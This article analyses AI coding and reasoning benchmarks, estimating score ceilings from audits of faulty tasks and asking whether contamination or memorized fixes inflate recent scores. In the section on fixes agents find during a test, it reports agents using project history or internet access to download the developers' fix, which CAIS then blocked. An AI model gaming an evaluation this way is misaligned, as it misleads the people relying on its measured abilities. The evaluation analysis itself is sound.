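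The organisers responded with their own audit, in which experts disagreed with 18 percent of the answers in a health-focused subset. The figure rose to 25 percent when the organisers counted disagreements differently, so part of the gap between the two audits may come from how each combined its experts' opinions.

The table applies each error rate to all the text-only questions, assuming that models can't pass any of the faulty ones. The last column shows what share of the sound questions a model that scored 61.4 percent would have passed.

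| Source of the error rate | Share faulty | Ceiling | Sound questions passed at 61.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' check | 18% | 82% | 75% |
| Organisers' check, counted differently | 25% | 75% | 82% |
| FutureHouse, contradicted answers | 30% | 70% | 88% |
| Ansari and colleagues, physics | 43% | 57% | More than 100% |

The rate of faulty questions in physics can't hold for the whole benchmark unless models sometimes give the same wrong answer as the key. A perfect model would have to match the wrong key on about a tenth of the faulty questions to score 61.4 percent. Physics may also just have a higher share of faulty questions than other subjects.

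Together, the FutureHouse and physics audits found faults in about 182 of 523 questions, or 35 percent. If the rest of the benchmark has the same fault rate, the ceiling is about 65 percent. If the rest has the organisers' rate of 18 percent, the ceiling is about 78 percent. The highest estimate, 82 percent, applies the organisers' rate to every question.

If the audits are right, scores should level off between 65 and 82 percent, most likely in the 70s. The best score is close to the bottom of that range, so a plateau in the next few points would be hard to interpret. The best model has almost nothing left to gain if the ceiling is 65 percent, but it still fails a quarter of the sound questions if the ceiling is 82 percent.

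A rerun on corrected questions could narrow this range. Ansari and colleagues cite HLE-Verified, a revised edition on which models reportedly score substantially higher after expert correction. FutureHouse has also released a smaller set of checked chemistry and biology questions. It chose them by comparing the official answers with published research, not by looking for questions that models had failed, so scores on this set wouldn't rise automatically. If the leading models score above 90 percent on this set but only about 60 percent on all 321 questions, faulty answers are probably lowering their scores.

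## When scores exceed the estimated ceiling

The best score on Humanity's Last Exam is already above its lowest estimated ceiling. Scores on two coding benchmarks have also passed the ceilings implied by audits.

A score above the estimated ceiling may mean the estimate was too low. The auditors may have called sound tasks faulty, or counted tasks with lenient tests as unsolvable even though correct solutions pass them. Models may also be good at guessing what an unfair test requires. But if models have seen the answers, the estimate may be right and the score may overstate what they can do.

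### SWE-bench Pro at 80.3 percent

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation in July.

An automated filter first read the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before looking at the filter's analysis, and found 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI ultimately estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

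The best score had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 of every 100 tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 percent must pass at least 10.3 of those 30, or 34 percent, even if it passes all 70 sound tasks. The minimum is 28 percent with the agents' count of broken tasks and 42 percent with the engineers'.

Lenient tests partly explain why scores exceed the estimated ceiling. The agent-assisted review found low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, in 4.1 percent of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks. The engineers named them as the most common issue for 9.4 percent, or about 69 tasks. Excluding these leaves about 170 and 180 flagged tasks, respectively, that could reject a correct solution because their tests are too strict or their prompts omit a requirement or point to the wrong behaviour. If models could pass none of them, the ceiling would be about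 77 or 75 percent, still below the score of 80.3 percent.

A model that scores 80.3 percent probably also fails some sound tasks, so it must pass more of the unfair ones to reach that score. The table assumes that the model passes every task with a lenient test.

| Sound tasks failed | Unfair tasks passed, agent-assisted review | Unfair tasks passed, engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 20% |
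| 5% | 31% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% | 47% |

Guessing could explain the lower figures. OpenAI's investigating agents could often resolve an unclear prompt by studying nearby code and the project's conventions, and a strong model can do the same during the test. The audit may also have wrongly counted some tasks as flawed. A score of 80.3 percent therefore does not prove that the model had seen the answers.

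OpenAI's February check of SWE-bench Pro found some contamination, but it was much rarer and milder than on SWE-bench Verified. None of the models OpenAI tested could reproduce a complete fix word for word. However, those models were older than the ones that now score around 80 percent.

The scores above the ceiling all come from Anthropic's own runs. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports 80.3 percent for Mythos 5, 80 percent for Fable 5 and 77.8 percent for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The next best model in its table, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 69.2 percent. The best score in June on the leaderboard run by Scale AI, the company that released SWE-bench Pro, was 59.1 percent, according to the website Wombatech. Scale AI uses a standard harness, so its scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

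### Fixes that agents can find during the test

An agent can also get an answer it never saw in training. Each task comes with a copy of the project's code, which may include the project's later history, with the developers' fix in it. An agent with internet access could download the repaired version.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, collected examples of agents doing both. It then hid the history from the agents and blocked access to GitHub before running the benchmark, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

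| Model | CAIS, standard harness | CAIS, OpenAI's harness | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |

If agents in Anthropic's runs had found many of the fixes, CAIS's scores for the two Claude models should have been clearly lower than Anthropic's. But one score matches Anthropic's and the other is higher. GPT-5.4 scored 3 points lower than OpenAI reported, even with OpenAI's harness. The safeguards, chance or different settings could explain that difference.

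These results may not apply to Mythos 5, which is not in the comparison. CAIS also warns that more powerful models may find other ways around its safeguards. Epoch AI takes similar precautions on SWE-bench Verified. According to its SWE-bench page, it deletes all history after the date of the issue and gives the agent no network access.

### The 31 almost impossible tasks

The evidence of contamination is stronger for SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, django-14725, GPT-5.2 named the "edit_only" parameter, which the task description doesn't mention, and predicted that the hidden tests would check for it.

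A model can know about the parameter without having memorized the benchmark, because the parameter appears in Django's public release notes. A developer who used a later version might know about it too. But the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can solve the issue from the prompt and the code as it was before the fix, when someone working on the project could not have looked the parameter up.

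OpenAI then examined its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For certain tasks, each model could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the problem description from memory. Opus 4.5, for example, reproduced the wording of a code comment, which would be very hard to work out by reasoning about the bug. OpenAI also found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems that were in their training data, because the data gives them details that the tests require but the prompt leaves out.

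The examples OpenAI published show that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI also competes with the other two developers. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that contamination can make rivals look better, so OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to abandon the benchmark. However, OpenAI included its own model in the criticism.

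The 31 tasks are probably among the 82 that OpenAI's audit found faulty, although OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly. If they are, no model is known to have passed the other 51, and the highest possible score rises from 83.6 to 89.8 percent. For a model that had never seen the fixes, the ceiling could still be close to 83.6.

This also changes how to interpret Opus 4.5's score of 80.9 percent. The model failed about 3 percent of the sound tasks if it passed none of the faulty ones, but about 11 percent if it passed 31 of them, as GPT-5.2 apparently did. In the second case, its distance from the audit's ceiling greatly understates how many sound tasks it failed.

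### SWE-bench Verified scores since November 2025

Opus 4.5's record stood for more than four months, which seemed to confirm a ceiling in the low 80s. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6. Then on 7 April, Anthropic reported 93.9 percent for Mythos Preview, and several later models have also passed 83.6 percent.

The last column of the table gives the smallest share of the 82 faulty tasks that each model must have passed, assuming it passed all 418 others.

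| Date | Model | Score | Faulty tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 0% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 0% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 0% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 63% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 24% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 70% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 73% |
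| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 76% |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from Polinder's *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* (2026), a post on the website of the AI firm DataNorth. The figures for Opus 4.7 and the three earliest models are self-reported scores listed on the SWE-bench page of There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products. R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview.

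Fable 5's score is an exception. Digital Applied (2026) found that its 95.0 percent, confirmed by the testing company Vals AI, was the only independently verified result on a leaderboard that listed 100 models in mid-June. Independent testing can catch a reporting error or an unusually favourable harness, but it can't rule out contamination, because any answers the model memorized in training would raise its score whoever runs the test.

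A model that scores 96 percent fails only 20 tasks. If no model had guessed or remembered anything, OpenAI would have been wrong about at least 62 of the 82 tasks it judged faulty, which is hard to believe after such a thorough review. Guessing must have helped somewhat, and OpenAI acknowledges that some models might think of creating the "get_annotation" function that pylint-4551 requires. But even if models guessed right on a quarter of the 82 tasks, the ceiling would be only about 88 percent.

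The new scores fit Brand and Denain's lower estimate of the error rate better. That estimate implies a ceiling between 90 and 95 percent, so models would have needed little guessing or memorization to reach the new scores. Epoch AI has kept the estimate, although its SWE-bench page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The scores don't establish which audit was more accurate, because contamination would raise them in either case.

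### Whether memory explains the jump

*Section 6*, a summary of the capability results in Mythos Preview's system card, describes how Anthropic checked those results for memorization. Anthropic used a Claude model to estimate the probability that each solution was memorized, then filtered out suspicious results at stricter and looser thresholds. Pass rates stayed stable at every threshold, and Mythos Preview's was always the highest.

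A stable pass rate after filtering is, on its own, weak evidence against memorization. Suppose Mythos Preview had passed 50 tasks purely from memory and the filter removed all of them. Its score would fall only from 93.9 to 93.2 percent, because it passed nearly all the remaining tasks too.

The newer model's lead over older models is more informative. If Opus 4.6 had failed those same 50 tasks, removing them would raise its score from 80.8 to 89.8 percent and cut the gap from 13 points to about 3. The reported pattern therefore counts against memory as the main cause of the jump, provided the filter removed the right tasks. It may have missed some, because a reviewer has very little evidence of memorization when one remembered function name is all that separates a solution from what an able programmer would write anyway.

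Training on a test's questions doesn't always raise a model's score. Anthropic found most of the question and answer text from CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts, in its training data. It then compared models' scores on the original questions with their scores on new variants that couldn't have been in that data. Mythos Preview scored 83.2 percent on the originals and 85.1 percent on the variants, and the other models also did slightly better on the variants. Anthropic left out results for MMMU-Pro, a test that uses images from textbooks and homework sites, because it couldn't easily make variants of equal difficulty.

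Someone could run a similar check on SWE-bench by renaming the function that an over-strict test requires, choosing a name just as natural as the original. A model that guesses the name should pass about as often as before, so a sharp drop in the score on these tasks would probably mean that the model had remembered the original name.

### Agreement with wrong labels

Faulty tasks can reveal contamination. A more capable model should match a wrong answer key less often, so skill can't easily explain an unusually high match rate.

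Land and Bikel found such a case among the six reward models in their panel. Their method had flagged questions with suspect answer keys in the benchmarks that ask for the best of two or four answers. On those questions, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the other reward models. Random guessing would agree at most 50 percent of the time.

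Skywork's developers trained the model on 40 million pairs of answers from public collections, the same kind of source that the benchmarks draw on. The training data may have included benchmark questions by accident. The developers may also have tuned the data or chosen between versions of the model in ways that favoured these benchmarks, even if the data contained none of the questions. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the developers have not released the training data for this version.

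A model may also agree with wrong keys because it shares a bias with the people or programs that wrote them, such as a preference for short answers. The researchers therefore treat high agreement as a reason to investigate, not as proof. On factual multiple-choice questions, the reward models showed no unusual agreement with wrong keys.

Developers could apply the same idea to coding benchmarks by keeping the faulty tasks and reporting them separately. On SWE-bench Verified, one score would cover the 418 tasks that OpenAI did not find faulty, and another would cover the 82 that it did. If a new model gained 2 points on the first group and 40 on the second, the developer would have good reason to check the training data. The comparison would work best for tasks whose tests demand an arbitrary name. On tasks with ambiguous requests, a model could also gain by getting better at working out what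 was meant.

### How contamination distorts a trend

Suppose two models each pass 97 percent of the 418 sound tasks. The older one passes none of the 82 faulty tasks, and the newer one passes 62 because it had access to the fixes. Their scores are 81.1 and 93.5 percent. The ceiling for a model without that access is still 83.6 percent, but this is no longer apparent from the newer model's score. A chart of the two scores would appear to show rapid progress even though there was none.

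That invented gap is almost as large as the real one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The example doesn't show that memory caused the real gap, and Anthropic's filter suggests that memory was not the main cause. Opus 4.5 had also seen some of the fixes, but that exposure alone did not raise its score above 81 percent.

Even a small amount of contamination matters when scores are this high. If every task is solvable, the rise from 80.8 to 93.9 percent in two months is a gain of 1.3 in log-odds, almost three-quarters of the gain between August 2024 and August 2025. If 5 of Mythos Preview's points came from memorized solutions and none of Opus 4.6's did, the log-odds gain would be half as large.

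Estimates built on these scores have the same problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* converted the two scores into time horizons, using task lengths estimated from the times of code changes. The 50 percent horizon rose from 6 to 34.4 hours, and the 80 percent horizon from 1.9 to 11 hours. The commenter had not published the method before because the benchmark seemed to level off well below 100 percent, and without a known ceiling the horizons "could really be anything".

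SWE-bench Pro may exaggerate progress as well. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on that benchmark, but on average only a month or two ahead on many other high-quality benchmarks. It mentions memorization as a possible concern. The difference could also mean the model is particularly good at coding. The trend may also include contaminated scores from earlier models.

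Developers have begun to move away from both benchmarks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February, and the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-bench Pro.

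## Checking whether progress slowed on other measures

Some of the later scores on SWE-bench Verified may include memorized fixes, so they can't show on their own whether models were still improving when the benchmark flattened, but other tests can help. If progress in coding is slowing, scores should rise more slowly on every good coding test from about the same time. Unsolvable tasks hold scores down only on the benchmark that contains them.

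### How to make the comparison

The comparison has four steps:

1. **Choose tests with headroom.** The best models should still fail many sound tasks, because a test on which they already score 97 percent will flatten whatever happens.
2. **Use separate sources of tasks.** SWE-bench Lite would be a poor check on SWE-bench Verified, since both come from the original SWE-bench and may share its faults.
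3. **Keep the models and dates the same.** Otherwise a difference between two tests may only reflect which models people ran on each.
4. **Fix the start of the plateau first.** Then compare the pace before and after that date on every test. Anyone who picks the date after seeing the other scores can usually find a slowdown somewhere.

| Suspect benchmark | Other tests of the same skill | Tests of other skills | Likely explanation |
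|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Rising | Rising | A ceiling, or another problem with that benchmark |
| Flat | Flat | Rising | A slowdown in that skill |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | A general slowdown |

The last two rows are less certain than the first. Several benchmarks built in the same way and at about the same time can reach their ceilings together.

New tests often leave room for higher scores but lack results for older models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 56.3 percent. The test still separates strong models, but to check the 2025 plateau against it, someone would also have to run the models of 2024 and 2025 on it.

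### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An index of many benchmarks has a longer history. Epoch AI introduced its Capabilities Index in October 2025. It combines at least four benchmark scores per model and draws on more than three dozen benchmarks. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ( a(C − D) )

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a sets how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is the same logistic curve as before. This is item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a single task. The benchmarks that models have in common link the rest, so the fit can compare two models that never took the same test.

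The index has an arbitrary scale, which Epoch AI fixes by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as Globaia explains alongside its chart of the index. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can move older scores by a few points, so comparisons over time should take all their scores from the same version.

Epoch AI first estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. It later used data from 1 September 2026 to estimate a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year.

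The table compares the best index score with the best score on SWE-bench Verified. At the starting point, the end of August 2024, the best index score was 130.0 and the best SWE-bench Verified score was 33.2 percent.

| End of | Best index score | Gain in half a year | Best SWE-bench Verified score | Gain in half a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 142.7 | 12.7 | 62.3 or 70.2% | 29.1 or 37.0 |
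| August 2025 | 150.0 | 7.3 | 74.9% | 12.6 or 4.7 |
| February 2026 | 156.2 | 6.2 | 80.9% | 6.0 |
| August 2026 | 162.5 | 6.3 | 96.0% | 15.1 |

The large first gain on the index came when reasoning models arrived, and the pace was fairly steady after that. In the half-year that OpenAI described as slow on SWE-bench Verified, the index rose by 6.2 points, compared with 7.3 before and 6.3 after. A difference of one point means little, because the 90 percent interval for the February 2026 record alone runs from 153.7 to 159.7.

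The contrast is clearer between late November 2025 and early April 2026, when the SWE-bench record didn't move. Over that period, the best index score rose from 153.1 to 158.6, a rate of about 15 points a year.

#### Comparing the same models on both measures

Records can come from different developers, so it is better to follow one developer's models. Claude Opus 4.5 has an index score of 150.0 and Opus 4.6 has 155.0, a gain of about four months of progress at the usual pace. But on SWE-bench Verified they scored 80.9 and 80.8 percent. A ceiling in the low 80s would produce this pattern.

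But the next model, Opus 4.7, gained almost 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and only one on the index. Contamination could explain the difference, and so could an improvement in coding that most of the other benchmarks don't measure. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 also have the same index score, although they are 6 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. The two measures are too loosely related for two or three models to settle the question.

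The index could also miss a real slowdown. If progress had fallen to half its usual pace after Claude Fable 5 set the index record in June 2026, a new record six months later would be about 3.6 points below Epoch AI's trend line. The 90 percent prediction interval for that date extends 3.7 points below the line, so even a slowdown that large would count as ordinary variation.

#### Anthropic's models since October 2025

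The index can also be applied to a single company. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate relies partly on internal models that outsiders can't test.

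Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's public models allow a rough check. The company's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), then by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). If the second period is extended to 1 September 2026, when Fable 5 was still the company's best model in the data, the ratio falls to 1.3.

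Some of this was catching up, since Anthropic's best model was about 3 points behind the record in September 2025 and held the record in June 2026. Still, these scores show no sign that Anthropic's progress slowed during the plateau.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, so they are closer to the skill that SWE-bench Verified tests. Kwa and colleagues model the chance that an AI system completes a task as

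p = σ( β(ln h − ln t) )

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the system's 50 percent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In the original trend, the time horizon doubled about every 207 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates are longer. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months for the 80 percent horizon, and in June Anthropic reported a doubling "roughly every four months".

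The change from 89 days to four months may not reflect a slowdown, because the estimates cover different models and one of them uses a different success rate. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. All of these estimates still imply faster progress than the original trend.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists a horizon of 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the models at either end of the plateau. The horizon doubled twice in the 182 days between their releases, or once every 91 days, which shows no sign of slowing.

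However, METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, running from 5 to 66 hours. If Opus 4.6's true figure were 5 hours and GPT-5's were exactly 3, the doubling time would be about eight months, longer than in the original trend. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left little evidence of where its ability ends. METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Until METR adds longer tasks, the measure is of little use for judging whether progress slowed later in 2026.

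The human completion times are another weak point. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the times come from a very small and biased sample of people. Kwa and colleagues used researchers' estimates for the 21 of their 169 tasks that had no human times. The doubling time stays the same if every time is too long by the same factor, but the trend is wrong if the errors grow with the length of the task.

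### Measures on which progress looks slower

Time horizons rose more slowly when METR calculated them from its project maintainers' decisions instead of the automatic grader's. With the automatic grader, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than three and a half doublings. With the maintainers' decisions, it rose from 2 minutes to 8, which is two doublings.

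METR warns against drawing strong conclusions from this difference in pace. Most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so the fitted curves extend well beyond the data. The 95 percent interval for the difference in doubling time is about 160 months wide and includes zero.

In September 2026, Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, inferred a flat horizon from OpenAI's chart of models' results on the company's own research tasks. Real research work is a valuable check because public benchmarks may exaggerate progress. But as with the plateau on SWE-bench Verified, a flat line is evidence of a slowdown only if enough of the unsolved tasks are solvable.

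Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied a version of the cross-benchmark check to four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's horizons, an index of maths benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to write working code without outside tools. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and compared how well each predicted the later ones.

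On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best, so progress continued without speeding up. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

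The three measures on which progress sped up all lean towards programming and maths. A computer can check answers in both fields, so developers can train models on them by rewarding correct results. Epoch AI warns that skills without such automatic checks may not have improved as quickly.

### How faulty tasks distort these measures

The other measures have faulty tasks too. If a share 1 − C of the tasks at every length is unsolvable, the chance of success in METR's model becomes

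p = C × σ( β(ln h − ln t) )

With C at 0.8, a model passes half of all tasks at the length where it passes 62.5 percent of the sound ones. To pass 80 percent of all tasks, it would have to pass every sound one, a rate the curve approaches but never reaches.

The table shows what happens to a model that would have a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 2 hours if every task were sound. A fivefold difference between the two horizons is typical of the models in Kwa and colleagues' study.

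| Unsolvable tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 5% | 8.8 hours | 86 minutes |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 20% | 5.5 hours | None |

The 50 percent horizon falls by almost half in the worst case, while the 80 percent horizon disappears. But if β is the same for every model, faults shrink every model's 50 percent horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time doesn't change. That makes the trend more trustworthy than any single horizon.

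METR's standard fit has no such ceiling, so it would produce an 80 percent horizon even if no model passed 80 percent of the tasks at any task length. That number would come from the shape of the curve rather than from observed results. Failures on short tasks can also lengthen the fitted 50 percent horizon, as they did for Opus 4.6.

This pattern is hard to interpret, as Claude Opus 4.5's results show. METR gave the model a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The first is nearly 11 times the second. In the table, a share of unsolvable tasks between 10 and 15 percent would produce that ratio, but so would a model that solves some long tasks and is careless on short ones. To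 find out which is true, someone would have to read the short tasks the model failed.

Faults that are more common among long tasks change the trend. If more than half of the tasks above eight hours were unsolvable, no model could pass half of them. The 50 percent horizon would then stop rising at around eight hours, however good the models became.

#### Faults inside an index

Faulty tasks affect the Capabilities Index because its formula assumes that a score of 100 percent is possible on every benchmark. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's tasks are unsolvable, and a model improves from passing 88 percent of the sound tasks to passing 98 percent, a gain of about 2 in log-odds. Its score on the whole benchmark rises only from 70.5 to 78.6 percent, a gain of 0.43 in log-odds. An index based on this benchmark alone would record about a fifth of the real improvement.

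Other benchmarks in the index dilute this error only if their scores still have room to rise and they are less flawed. Epoch AI's maths index, for instance, included FrontierMath problems from before that benchmark was corrected.

There is a fix when the ceiling is known. For its WeirdML index, Epoch AI rescaled each score before fitting:

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate)

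On a task with a guessing rate of 10 percent and a maximum score of 80 percent, a raw score of 66 percent rescales to 80 percent. The same rescaling would work for SWE-bench Verified if researchers agreed on its maximum score.

Faulty tasks mostly hide progress. A continued rise on other measures is therefore stronger evidence of progress than a flat stretch is of a slowdown, unless contamination caused the rise.

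### Whether "slowing" depends on the scale

A deeper problem with comparing the pace of progress is that no scale of AI ability is known to have equal units. A rise from 40 to 50 percent on a test may not be the same amount of improvement as a rise from 80 to 90 percent, which makes it hard to establish that models gained less ability in one year than in another.

The table shows how much this matters. It gives the horizons and Epoch AI index scores of four models from Lee's list, and the pace of improvement between them on three scales.

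| Period | Hours of horizon gained per year | Doublings of the horizon per year | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 (March 2023 to December 2024) | 0.3 | 1.9 | 9.3 |
| o1 to GPT-5 (to August 2025) | 3.7 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (to February 2026) | 18 | 4.0 | 10.0 |

Progress became more than 50 times as fast measured in hours and twice as fast measured in doublings, but its speed hardly changed on the index. In the last period, progress slowed slightly on the index and sped up on the other two scales. The four models rank in the same order on all three scales.

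Each scale has an oddity. Measured in hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all progress before it, because the horizon rose from less than 5 hours to 12. Counting doublings avoids that, but nobody has shown that going from one minute to two is the same improvement as going from one day to two. The index treats a rise from 50 to 73 percent as equal to one from 73 to 88 on the same benchmark because it uses a logistic curve, which is a modeling assumption Epoch AI chose.

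The same objection applies to the 2024 speed-up. Many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as the first reasoning models. If the new tests separate models more sharply than the old ones did, steady improvement could look like acceleration. The index corrects for this by estimating *a* for each benchmark, but the correction works only if every benchmark follows the same S-curve.

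#### Comparisons that don't need equal units

The cross-benchmark check doesn't need a perfect scale, because it only compares whether models that tied on one test also tied on others. Stretching or squeezing a scale can't create or remove a tie. Whatever an index point is worth, Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 across many benchmarks but no better on SWE-bench Verified.

The order of scores alone can show that models were still improving, but not whether they improved less than in the year before. A claim about pace needs units, and it is safest to state them, for example by saying that the index rose by 6.2 points in one half-year and 7.3 in another.

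Comparing the leading developer with one that is behind can test whether a bend comes from the scale. Suppose the leader's progress appears to slow in August, when it reaches 150 on some index. If the scale compresses scores above 150, a developer six months behind will appear to slow the following February, when it also reaches 150. If progress across the field really slowed in August, both developers will slow in August, at different scores.

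Another option is to measure progress in money, a unit people already care about. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By a very uncertain estimate, people spend about $2,500 for each one percent of speed-up. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent.

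Such a contest has no answer key that could contain errors and no pass mark that could create a ceiling. However, the agents started from a program that was already highly optimised, so further gains may have been hard to find for reasons unrelated to their ability.

A chart of best scores also leaves out progress in lowering costs. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company reported that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If developers shift effort toward making models cheaper, the best scores could rise more slowly even if the technology improves as fast as before.

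### A slowdown in a single skill

A slowdown could also affect coding alone. Scores would then flatten on several coding tests that draw their tasks from separate sources, while maths and science scores kept rising. A broad index could easily fail to show this because gains elsewhere would offset it, so the right comparison is with other individual coding tests.

Other measures don't show a slowdown in the second half of 2025 and early 2026. METR's time horizons, which are measured on separate software tasks, doubled about twice. Scores on SWE-bench Pro also rose steeply, though contamination may explain some of the increase.

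The slowdown could be narrower still and affect only work that is hard to check automatically. Kwa and colleagues looked for something like this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length. But the researchers found that models improved at a similar rate on both, with no plateau specific to the messier half.

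Their data end in early 2025, before the plateau on SWE-bench Verified began. The maintainers' reviews cover part of the later period and give some sign of slower progress in code quality, but they include only five models. To test this properly, METR could ask the same maintainers to review patches from 2026 models, mixed with some of the old patches to check that their standards had not changed.
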